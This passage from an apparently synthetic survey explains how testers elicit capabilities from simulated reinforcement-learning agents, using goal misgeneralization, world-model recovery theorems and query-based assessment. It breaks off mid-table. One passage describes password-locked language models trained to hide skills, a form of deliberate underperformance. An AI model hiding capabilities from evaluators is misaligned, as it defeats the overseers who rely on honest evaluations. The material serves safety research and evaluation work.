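# Eliciting capabilities from reinforcement-learning agents trained in simulation

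## What elicitation means for an agent that cannot be asked

Capability elicitation means finding out how well an AI system can perform a task, as opposed to how well it performs when nobody intervenes. With a large language model, a tester can start by asking in text for the best possible answer to a task. Programs trained by deep reinforcement learning to play a game or move a robot usually can't be asked this way, because they take in screen pixels or joint-sensor readings and put out button presses or motor commands. To find out what such a program can do, a tester has to change its goal input, surroundings, opponents, computing time or weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

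Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses deep neural networks, which let the agent work from raw input such as an image.

### An agent in a maze

Suppose a developer trains an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The maze exists only in a simulator, a program that keeps track of the walls, the cheese and the agent and computes the result of each move. At every time step, the simulator gives the agent an observation, here a picture of the maze from above. The agent returns an action, which is one step up, down, left or right. The simulator moves the agent unless a wall blocks the move, then issues a reward of 1 if the agent has reached the cheese and 0 otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this cycle as $S_t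 \to A_t \to (R_{t+1}, S_{t+1})$, for state, action, reward and next state. One complete run is an episode. Here, it ends when the agent reaches the cheese or has made 200 moves, and the simulator then builds a new maze.

The function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes is the policy, written $\pi$. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. The reward function is the rule that scores states or actions, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total of those scores. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives that total as

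$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0\right],$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state, $a_t$ the action at step $t$, $R$ the reward function and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over everything that chance may bring. The maze agent can earn only 1 or 0 in an episode, so for this agent $V$ is simply the probability of reaching the cheese. When training ends, the developer normally freezes the weights. The reward function has shaped them, but the finished policy runs without it.

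*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one such agent, a network with 3.5 million weights trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent went to it in some mazes but in others ignored it and headed for the top-right corner.

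### What a low score can mean

Suppose a tester puts the cheese at the bottom right, runs 100 episodes, and the agent reaches it in only 12. The most obvious explanation is that the agent lacks a skill, but the result doesn't show which one, because most tasks need several at once. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that must fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent has to recognize that the hidden reward still exists, remember where it is, and find a way there. One failure can't show which of these went wrong, though good results on tasks that need only memory or only navigation would narrow it down.

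The agent may also be competently doing something else, such as heading for the corner where the cheese used to be. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's skill carries over to new conditions but its goal does not. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that an agent in the video game CoinRun still gets through the levels but no longer goes after the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose task was to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and which had trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected one penalty after another, even though its observations included its past reward. This more competent behaviour earned a lower score than standing still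 or moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

The same agent failed quite differently when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. It still had the ability to navigate, but the flipped picture did not trigger it.

In the remaining case, no input calls for the skill. For example, a tester may want to know whether the maze agent can reach the bottom-right corner when the cheese is at the top right. The policy may well have the route-finding skill to get there, but nothing in the picture of the maze marks the bottom-right corner as the destination.

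### Capability as a maximum over interventions

These cases call for a distinction between performance, which is the success rate under one particular set of conditions, and capability, which is what the agent can reliably achieve under some allowed set of inputs and changes. A working definition makes the second depend on the first. Fix a task $T$ with a clear test of success, and a set $\mathcal{I}$ of interventions that the tester may make, including the option of changing nothing. The capability of the policy $\pi$ on the task is then its best success rate over that set:

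$$C_{\mathcal{I}}(\pi,T)=\max_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\;\Pr(\text{success on }T\mid \pi, i).$$

Elicitation is any procedure for finding that maximum, or getting close to it.

Suppose, to see how much depends on $\mathcal{I}$, that the maze agent also receives the coordinates of a target square. A policy that takes a description of a goal as input is called goal-conditioned. Suppose also that in training the target was always the square with the cheese, somewhere at the top right. The task is to reach the bottom-right corner within 200 moves, in mazes the agent has not seen before. The figures below are invented.

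| What the tester may change | Best intervention found | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default play) | None | 5% |
| Goal input | Set the target to the bottom-right corner | 40% |
| Goal input and surroundings | Also move the cheese there and repaint the walls in a colour used in training | 75% |
| Goal input, surroundings and weights | Also train for 1,000 more episodes with the cheese at the bottom right | 98% |

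The percentage can never fall from one row to the next, because each row allows every intervention allowed in the row above. An operator who can only type in coordinates will get 40% out of the agent, while someone with a copy of the weights and a simulator can get 98%. It therefore makes little sense to ask which row gives the agent's true capability, and a claim about capability is incomplete unless it states which interventions are allowed.

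The set must also exclude anything that supplies the skill being tested. A tester who removed every wall would see the agent reach the corner almost every time, but would learn nothing about its ability to solve mazes. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), a study of language models trained to hide skills until a password appeared, applies the same limit to prompts. It defines a model as having a capability if the model exhibits it for some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For example, a tester may ask a model to translate like a professional, but may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt when testing its French vocabulary. Similarly, a tester may move the cheese in the maze but may not paint the correct route on the floor, at least if the task is to find the route.

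Taking a maximum can also overstate an intervention's success rate. Suppose a tester tries 100 interventions in 20 mazes each, and every intervention has a true success rate of 10%. There is about a two-in-three chance that the best one will succeed in at least 6 mazes, an apparent rate of at least 30%. The tester can avoid this error by picking the winner on one batch of mazes and measuring its success rate on a fresh batch.

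### Where finding a skill turns into teaching it

The last row of the table, fine-tuning (further training on a new task), changes the policy's weights, whereas the other rows change only its goal inputs or surroundings. If the tester may change the weights without limit, the maximum no longer depends on the trained policy, because enough training would turn any starting weights into a good solver of the new task. The 98% would then reflect the network's design and the amount of further training.

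Calling an agent capable of a task means more if the training allowed to elicit the capability is limited. Shah and colleagues propose, provisionally, that a model is capable of a task if a developer can quickly tune it to do the task well, where "quickly" is relative to learning the task from scratch. If a fresh network needs 200,000 episodes to reach 98% and the maze agent needs 1,000, the agent had already learned something useful for the task. It had learned almost nothing useful if the fresh network needs only 1,200. Even the first result doesn't show what the agent had learned. It may have had a general skill of finding routes, which the new training only redirected to another corner. Or it may only have been able to tell walls from floor, which any maze learner needs and which would also shorten the new training.

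Researchers working on language models have met the same difficulty. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate training that makes already accessible behaviour more likely from training that makes new behaviour accessible. They count a behaviour as accessible only if the model can produce it within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Without that limit, nearly any behaviour would count, because a language model gives some tiny probability to nearly every string of words. Likewise, a maze agent that moved at random would have some chance of solving any maze, but for a route of 30 moves with four directions to choose from, that chance is $4^{-30}$, about one in a billion billion.

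Their mathematics shows how large a gain reweighting alone can bring. Suppose that training rewards an output $y$ by $R(y)$ but penalises departures from the original probabilities $p_0(y)$, with $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty. The best new distribution is then proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. A behaviour that was originally a thousand times less likely than its rival overtakes it once its advantage in reward exceeds $\beta\ln 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$. At an advantage of $10\beta$, it is about 22 times more likely. A tester who saw only the typical behaviour before and after training would think that a new skill had appeared, although the model had already been producing it about once in a thousand attempts.

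Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make the related point that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical before tuning. They propose to count the bits of useful information that tuning writes into the weights:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right].$$

Each term is the number of bits the model needed to encode the $i$-th correct answer just before training on it, minus the average number the finished model needs on new examples. If a model stays 4 bits above its final level for 10 examples and then drops to that level, the sum is 40 bits. If the drop comes only after 10,000 examples, the sum is 40,000 bits. The measure requires a list of correct answers, which an agent that learns from reward does not have, so it cannot be applied unchanged to the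 maze agent. The underlying idea still applies, which is to record how much the agent had to learn as well as how well it did afterwards.

### Elicitation as an upper bound

In AI risk assessment, elicitation often has the more demanding sense of putting an upper bound on the performance a system might reach once it is in use. The table gives no such bound. If a tester searches among goal inputs and surroundings and finds 75%, the maximum is at least 75%, but some untried arrangement may do better. To establish an upper bound, a risk assessor needs an argument that the search missed nothing important. Greenblatt and colleagues concede that the same problem affects their own definition, since it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability when a prompt nobody has found might bring it out.

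One way to build the argument is to compare the testers' effort with a bad actor's. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, aims to estimate the score a model could likely reach if a motivated bad actor enhanced it through fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation. If the testers are more skilled than that person and work harder, their best result can stand in for the bound. The paper acknowledges that further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort remains an open question. Stopping early can miss large gains. Glazunov and Brand, whose work the paper cites, raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason in steps.

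Comparing efforts works when the worry is what people might do with a system, but it helps less when ordinary use might bring out behaviour that no test did, as when a robot enters a kind of room its testers never built. The assessor then has to argue that the tests covered the conditions the system will meet, which requires knowing a good deal about both how it was trained and where it will be used.

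### What trying could mean

Philosophers distinguish what someone does from what they can do. A good swimmer sitting on the beach can still swim, because she would swim if she tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to machine learning. Roughly, a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it tried.

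They arrive at the condition by criticising a simpler view, which they take to be the usual one among practitioners, that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some background conditions. This is the maximum defined above, with a threshold for reliability. They object that it counts coincidental success as ability. A person who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries will sort that collection perfectly and still be unable to detect a forgery. Similarly, when the cheese is at the top right of the maze, an agent that always walks to the top right will find it nearly every time, without any ability to look for cheese.

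Harding and Sharadin say that a model is "trying" to do a task, with no inner effort required, when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at that task. They suggest a behavioural test in which the output should change when the tester alters something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the tester alters something irrelevant. For example, a policy that is looking for cheese will change its route if the tester moves the cheese, but not if the tester repaints the walls. Episodes that fail the test count neither for nor against the capability.

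The test for coincidence is useful, though a tester can get much the same protection by defining the task as reaching cheese placed anywhere in the maze. The conditional account differs from a plain success rate mainly in how it treats failures. Suppose that in 100 mazes the agent walks to the old corner 75 times and sets off for the cheese 25 times, reaching it in 24 of those. Its performance is 24%, but its success rate when it tries is 96%. The second number needs care because the mazes in which the agent "tries" may be the easy ones. Mini and colleagues found that their policy's choice of destination depended on how close the cheese was to the point where the two routes parted, even after they controlled for the number of steps. Harding and Sharadin themselves warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts.

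The conditional "it would succeed if it tried" is harder to assess for a policy that never heads for the target under any input. Harding and Sharadin raise the same problem with an imaginary language model whose safety training worked so well that it never attempts to write hate speech. The conditional might still be true of that model, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. In response, Harding and Sharadin consider requiring that the model have some practically available action by which it would succeed. For the maze agent, this means asking whether any allowed intervention makes it head for the target, so the conditional account leads back to the maximum. They leave open what the right test of trying is for models trained from scratch by reinforcement learning.

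A sceptic would say that the question has no answer because there is nothing to elicit. A policy with one fixed reward is a function from observations to actions, and training has already pushed it towards its best performance on the one thing that earned reward. It has no instructions to obey or disobey, and it cannot underperform on purpose. Testing it in a different maze shows what the same function does there, while changing its weights produces a different function. On this view, a policy has no hidden capabilities, and the idea is borrowed from people and language models, where it is useful.

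Much of this is right, especially for the trained task under training conditions, where default play is a fair guide to capability unless extra computing time would help. But "what it does" covers the policy's response to every possible observation, and only a tiny fraction of those responses have been seen. The network that Mini and colleagues examined had frozen weights and had been trained on a single reward, yet it headed for at least two different destinations. Across about 5,000 mazes, a simple statistical model that used three distances predicted which one it would choose with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Moving the cheese redirected the policy, and changing just one of the 32,768 numbers that the network computes at a middle layer often did too, although the researchers could not send it to every square. A tester who had watched only default play would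 have missed all of this. The sceptic can correctly answer that moving the cheese only samples the same function at another point, but for agents of this kind, elicitation consists largely of choosing which points to sample. The objection still holds for changes to the weights, because the policy that passes the test is then no longer the one that the tester set out to examine.

Simulators make that sampling easy. A tester can reset a maze to its exact starting state and run the same policy a thousand times without the policy learning from the repetition, which no experimenter can do with a rat. The tester can also copy the state halfway through an episode and compare two futures that differ in one detail, such as whether a door is open, which is what a test of relevant and irrelevant changes requires. The tester doesn't always need to see inside the agent. *Autonomous Capability Assessment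 of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) describes a method that queries an agent through a simulator and uses the responses to infer the conditions under which each capability applies and the effects it has.

A tester can edit a simulator to produce a maze that could never have come up in training, but if the agent then stands still, the result is as ambiguous as it was with the upside-down view. To choose an informative edit, the tester needs to know how the agent was trained. Mini and colleagues knew where the cheese had always been in training, so they were able to expose their network's second destination by moving the cheese.

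## What a policy's choices can prove about what it has learned

A tester can learn a lot from an agent that accepts complicated goals, even without knowing how it was trained. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that reaches multi-step goals nearly as often as possible must have learned how its environment behaves. They also showed how to recover this knowledge from the agent's choices alone.

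Suppose the maze has an icy square. When the agent steps right from it, the agent usually moves one square, but with probability 0.3 it slides two. The 0.3 is a transition probability, and $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A world model here is a set of estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ with a known limit on their error. Anyone with accurate estimates for every state and action could simulate the whole environment.

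### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem concerns goal-conditioned policies. The simplest goal specifies some acceptable states or actions and a time (now, the next step, or eventually). A tester can string such goals into a sequence, which the agent must complete in order, and can offer several sequences, of which the agent must complete only one. For example, a cleaning robot may have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal offers two sequences of three sub-goals each. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so this one has depth 3.

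The failure rate $\delta$ is measured relative to the best possible policy, so an agent is not penalized for bad luck that would have made any policy fail. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on a goal if its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest probability that any policy could reach. For example, if the best policy succeeds half the time and $\delta=0.1$, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time.

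Suppose that an agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on every goal of depth up to $n$, where $n$ is greater than 1. Its choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability. If $P$ is the true value and $\hat P$ the estimate, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with $P=0.5$ and an agent with $\delta=0.1$, the limit on the error is about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.0105 at depth 5,001, so multiplying the depth by about a hundred divides the limit by ten. If the goals are deep enough, the limit stays small even when the failure rate is high. With $\delta=0.9$, it is about 0.032 at depth 5,001.

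### Finding where the preference switches

The tester recovers the probability of sliding on the ice by offering the agent two incompatible goals and watching which one it pursues. One goal is to step right, then try the icy step ten times and slide at most $k$ times. The other is to step left, then make the same ten attempts and slide more than $k$ times. The agent's first move commits it to one goal.

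After that move, the agent cannot affect the ice. It has no time limit and can always walk back to the icy square to try again, so its best chance of reaching either goal depends only on the probability of sliding. With a true probability of 0.3, the best chances are as follows.

| $k$ | At most $k$ slides in 10 | More than $k$ slides in 10 | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | Left |
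| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Left |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Left |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Right |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Right |

The tester starts with $k=0$, reads the agent's first move, then repeats this with $k=1$, $k=2$ and so on. The agent never has to carry out the ten tries, because its first move shows which option it chose. A perfect agent switches from left to right at $k=3$, so the tester estimates the probability as 3/10. If the true probability were 0.6, the agent would switch at $k=6$.

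An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but not far from the right one. With $\delta=0.1$, it may choose the worse goal only if that goal's chance of success is at least 90% of the better one's. At $k=2$ the chances are 0.383 and 0.617, a ratio of 62%, so the agent must still step left and the estimate stays at 0.3. An agent with $\delta=0.4$ could step right at $k=2$, so the tester would get an estimate of either 0.2 or 0.3.

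The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let $X$ be the number of slides in $N$ tries, and let $k^*$ be the value at which the agent switches. If the failure rate is at most $\delta$, then $\Pr(X\le k^*)$ and $\Pr(X\ge k^*)$ must both be at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$, which is a little under one half when $\delta$ is small. The switch therefore happens near the median. The one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, turns this into

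$$\left|\frac{k^*}{N}-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{N(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each try uses two sub-goals (get to the icy square and step right, then land in the correct place), and the opening move uses one more. So $N$ tries need a depth of $n=2N+1$, and substituting $N=(n-1)/2$ gives the bound in the theorem. A depth of 51 allows 25 tries, and a depth of 5,001 allows 2,500. The tester can find the switch among 2,500 values of $k$ in about 12 questions by repeatedly halving the range, instead of checking each value.

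The proof also requires the agent to do well only on the goals the tester uses, not on every goal of that depth, as the theorem assumes. Those goals are unwieldy, though, because "at most three slides in ten" is shorthand for a list of every order in which the slides could come. The two goals together cover 1,024 orders for ten tries and more than a million for 20.

Richens and colleagues also give a simpler procedure with weaker guarantees. In the maze, an experimenter could ask the agent to choose between sliding once and making $m$ icy steps in a row without sliding. If the true probability of sliding is 0.3, the chance of avoiding a slide is $0.7^3=0.343$ over three steps and $0.7^4=0.240$ over four. A perfect agent therefore prefers the run without slides when $m=3$ and the single slide when $m=4$. Together, these choices show that the probability is between about 0.276 and 0.318. Cifuentes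 (2026) proved in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that two-option questions of this kind are enough to recover the model. The error shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original bound.

### An agent that looks one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful information about agents that can handle only goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem to find out whether this was a weakness of their method. It concerns an agent that pursues only immediate goals, which require the next state to belong to some set. Even if the agent chooses perfectly, its choices place no limit on any transition probability.

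Given an immediate goal, a perfect agent picks whichever action is most likely to achieve it. Its choices therefore reveal at most a ranking of its actions, with possible ties, and not the probability that any of them will succeed. To prove this, suppose that every action in an environment has the same effects. Any choice is then as good as any other, so the environment is consistent with whatever the agent does, and the probability of reaching a given state in it can be anything from 0 to 1.

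Longer goals are informative because they make the agent weigh one number of successes against another. An agent can know that stepping right gives it the best chance of reaching a square without knowing whether that chance is 10% or 90%. But to choose well between "at most three times in ten" and "more than three times in ten", it needs a fairly good estimate of that chance.

### The procedure on agents that sometimes fail completely

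Richens and colleagues tested the simpler procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. For every amount of experience and every depth of goal, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee about them.

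The procedure still worked, with the average error falling from 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10 to 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200 or more. Deeper goals helped little when the agent had little experience. With 500 steps, going from depth 10 to depth 600 lowered the error only to 0.155.

A rough calculation suggests that the remaining error came mostly from the agents' own limited data. The environment had 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 steps spread evenly would give 100 observations of each. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03, almost exactly the error the procedure reached. The procedure had therefore probably recovered nearly everything the agents had learned, including their inaccurate estimates.

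This success is less surprising because the agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. When a goal required comparing two probabilities, they computed both from their own estimates and picked the larger. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover these estimates from the agents' choices, but not that it would work on a neural network trained by reinforcement learning without an explicit model, for which the theorem's conclusion is much more interesting.

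Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, later proved a guarantee that needs only a low average failure rate $\bar\delta$ over the test goals, which comes closer to the conditions of the experiment. The average error of the recovered probabilities is then at most about

$$\frac{t_\gamma}{\sqrt{N}}+\frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)},\qquad c(\gamma)=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma},\quad t_\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}},$$

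plus a term that shrinks like $1/N$, for any $\gamma$ between 0 and ½. The first part shrinks as the number of tries $N$ grows, but the second does not. Because $c(\gamma)$ is always below 1, an average failure rate of 4% leaves room for an average error of more than 0.04 however deep the goals are.

### How much the theorem offers a tester

Most game-playing agents and robot controllers can't take this test, because they have no input for a goal such as "step on the ice ten times and slide at most three times". Richens and colleagues mention several goal-conditioned agents that accept goals written in temporal logic, the notation the theorem uses, and suggest using the procedure to debug them.

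The environment must also be finite, its rules must not change over time, and the agent must see its full state. Every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes many ordinary tasks. A robot that drops and breaks a glass can't return to the state where the glass was whole, so it can't try the same step ten times within one episode.

The guarantee is also weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 10,000, an agent with $\delta=0.1$ at depth 5,001 could be wrong by about 0.0002, which is twice the probability. The agent could therefore treat a rare but serious event, such as a robot falling down the stairs, as impossible and still satisfy the theorem.

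*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, stresses that the guarantee covers even agents that usually fail. This is true at any given depth, but to make the error very small, a tester needs an agent that keeps the same failure rate as the goals get deeper. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that an agent can't do this indefinitely if it is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone. For any failure rate below 1, the agent exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that is 1% less likely than the best policy to complete each sub-goal would have less than 1% of the best policy's chance of completing 500 in a row.

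Lu and colleagues therefore propose checking one transition at a time. Their procedure asks the same kind of either-or question and works out the range of probabilities that the agent's choices imply. It certifies the transition if the true value falls within that range. At $n=100$, their guarantee limited the error to 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the original bound. But the tester must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it.

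In a simulator, the true transition probabilities are easy to obtain, because somebody programmed them or because the tester can measure them by running the same step thousands of times. The tester can then compare them with what the agent's choices imply, to find out which parts of the environment the agent has learned. Lu and colleagues tested this in a maze of 625 states. They placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and a pen and a sheet of paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a near-optimal route, but when its task was to write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

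The theorem assumes a low failure rate, but checking this outside a simulator is circular. To measure the failure rate, the tester must know how well the best policy would do, which depends on the probabilities the tester hopes to recover. Lu and colleagues show that the assumption is needed. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks nearly optimal. A tester who assumed the agent was competent could then accept the false model as true.

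Richens and colleagues offer a way around this for testers who want to know what the agent believes. If the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including any false beliefs. However, an agent may have learned an accurate model and still plan badly with it. Its choices would then show less than it knows, but a probe (a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity) might still find that knowledge.

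A recovered model also does not show that the agent plans. An enormous table listing the right first move for every goal would pass the test and contain all the information in a world model, but it would not simulate the ice or compare two futures. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes the model.

An accurate world model contains enough information to work out good behaviour for any well-defined objective, so a tester could extract the model from an agent and use it with a planning program to solve tasks the agent has never attempted. But much of the skill would then come from the planning program. To show that the agent itself has a capability, the tester still has to find an allowed input that makes the agent perform the task.

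Even a perfect record on new goals doesn't show that an agent has learned what causes what in its environment. Suppose a lamp and a fan always switch on in the same time step. An agent can learn exactly which actions lead to which states without learning whether the lamp triggers the fan or the fan triggers the lamp. This gap affects its performance only if the environment changes, for example if someone unplugs the lamp. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, which shows that agents that adapt to enough changes in their environment must have learned its causal structure. They conclude that adapting to changes in an environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

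### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and sees everything relevant. Cifuentes removes both assumptions, but the result is weaker. If the agent chooses at random, the tester has to find where its preferred first move changes from left to right. This works only for failure rates below one half, because an agent that chose between the two goals by coin toss would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate while revealing nothing. The limit on the error is also larger. For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, it is about 0.19 instead of 0.105 at depth 51, and about 0.013 instead of 0.0105 at depth 5,001.

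These figures assume the tester knows the exact probability of each first move. In practice, a tester may see only one sampled move each time they ask a question, so they would have to repeat each question many times. *Math for AI safety* lists a similar open problem for the companion theorem about changed environments, which is to establish how many experiments a tester needs if each one returns a single sampled action.

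Cifuentes's result on hidden states implies that even an agent to which every state looks the same must know the transition probabilities if it does well on the test goals. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. An agent that wanders blindly will eventually reach the icy square and step right as often as required, so it can complete the goal without noticing. Only the first move takes intelligence, because the agent has to know how likely a slide is to choose it well. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

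If the goals refer only to what the agent can see, the guarantee no longer holds. For an agent that sees the same thing in every state, the best behaviour doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so they can't be inferred from its choices. Nayebi reaches a compatible conclusion for tests about future observations. When different hidden mechanisms produce identical observations, a tester can't infer from good performance which mechanism is at work. Nayebi can still prove that the agent must have some kind of memory that distinguishes between pasts that lead to clearly different futures. This weaker conclusion is more realistic for a robot with a camera, which never sees the full state of a room.

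### Learning when each skill works

A tester may have practical questions about an agent, such as when its pick-up command works and how often that command fails. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* answers such questions with QACE (query-based autonomous capability estimation), which treats the agent as a black box that accepts named instructions.

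The researchers' main example is a robot that serves in a café. It can pick up an item only if its arm is empty, its battery has charge, and it is in the same place as the item. When it tries under these conditions, it ends up holding the item with probability 0.7 and loses its charge with probability 0.2, and nothing happens with probability 0.1. At the start, the robot's user knows only that a skill called "pick item" exists.

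For each skill and each relevant yes-or-no statement about the world, such as "the robot has charge", QACE tests whether the skill requires the statement to be true, requires it to be false, or works either way. To find out whether the robot needs charge to move, QACE first has it try to move with a charged battery. If the robot moves, that rules out the possibility that it needs an empty battery. QACE then has it try with an empty battery, and if the robot stays put, the only remaining possibility is that it needs charge. QACE determines each skill's effects in the same way, by checking whether the skill makes a statement true, makes it false or leaves it unchanged.

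The hard part is getting the robot into a situation where two of the possibilities predict different outcomes. QACE uses a planning program to write instructions that lead to such a situation regardless of any random outcomes along the way. If the robot can't carry out the instructions, QACE looks for another starting state. Once QACE has determined which effects are possible, it estimates their probabilities by counting. If the robot picks up the item in 70 of 100 attempts, the estimate is 0.7.

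The researchers tested QACE on five simulated agents: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driver, an emergency responder and a controller for a building's lifts. The comparison method, GLIB, has the agent pursue goals far from its starting state and learns from what happens. Both methods learned from one problem with at most seven objects and then predicted outcomes in problems with about twice as many. QACE learned an almost exact description of all five agents. The café robot's software didn't work with GLIB, but on the other four agents QACE needed at most 4% of the samples that one version of GLIB took to reach its best accuracy. QACE also finished sooner on three of those four. GLIB was slightly faster on the warehouse robot, an easy case.

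The method requires a simulator that can start the agent from chosen states, run the same instructions several times (five in these tests) and report which statements are true after each step. The simulator must also reveal the full state, which only the agent may change. The researchers suggest that a tester could do without a simulator where mistakes are harmless, but they leave open when it is safe to test a real robot this way.

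The tester also has to supply the right list of statements. Suppose the café robot picks up an item 90% of the time on a dry floor and 30% of the time on a wet one, but the list has no statement about the floor. If half the trials take place on a wet floor, QACE will report a success rate of about 60%, which is wrong in both conditions. The proof that QACE's description is complete assumes that the list contains every statement that matters.

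All five test agents ran on planning software, so the results don't show how well QACE would describe a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning. QACE might apply to such a policy if it accepted named commands. A policy that only turns camera images into motor commands doesn't accept named commands, so a tester would first have to find some other input that brings out its separate skills.

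## Changing the goal or reward the agent is given

If a policy takes a goal as input, a tester can give it a new goal without changing its weights. The maze agent's goal input was a pair of coordinates. Newer agents accept much richer inputs, including a body pose, a movement to copy, or a reward function that the tester writes after training.

### Goals as an input

A value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from a given state. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues proposed adding the goal as a second input. A single network could then assign the same square of a maze a high value when the target is on the left and a low value when it is on the right. A policy that learns from such a value function also takes the goal as an input.

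Training is difficult because an agent that starts out moving randomly rarely reaches a distant target and earns a reward. In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts with the goal they did reach. Suppose the maze agent sets out for the bottom-right corner and ends up at the left wall. The training program stores the episode twice, once as a failure to reach the corner and once as a success at reaching that spot by the wall. The second copy contains a reward, so the agent can learn from it.

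A target state can still express only a narrow range of goals. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that it amounts to a reward of 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere. A tester who wants a robot to walk backwards with its arms raised, anywhere in the room, cannot describe that behaviour with a single target state.

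### Turning a reward into a prompt

Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, let a tester write a new reward function for a trained policy and convert that function into a latent prompt, a vector $z$ that selects one of the policy's learned behaviours.

The method starts from the successor measure, which counts how often a policy will visit each state in the future. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, define it in a form that, for separate states, comes to

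$$M^{\pi}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_{t+1}=s'\mid s,a,\pi).$$

Here the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ afterwards. The discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later visits count for less. Rewards do not appear in the formula. To get the expected total for any reward function $r$, one multiplies the count for each state by the reward there and adds up the results:

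$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^{\pi}(s'\mid s,a)\,r(s').$$

An agent starts in the middle of three squares in a row. It can stay, step left or step right, but once it enters the left or right square it can never leave. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) tests the method in an environment of this shape. With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent's discounted visits across the three squares always add up to $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$.

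| First action | What the agent does next | Middle | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Remains there | 0 | 10 | 0 |
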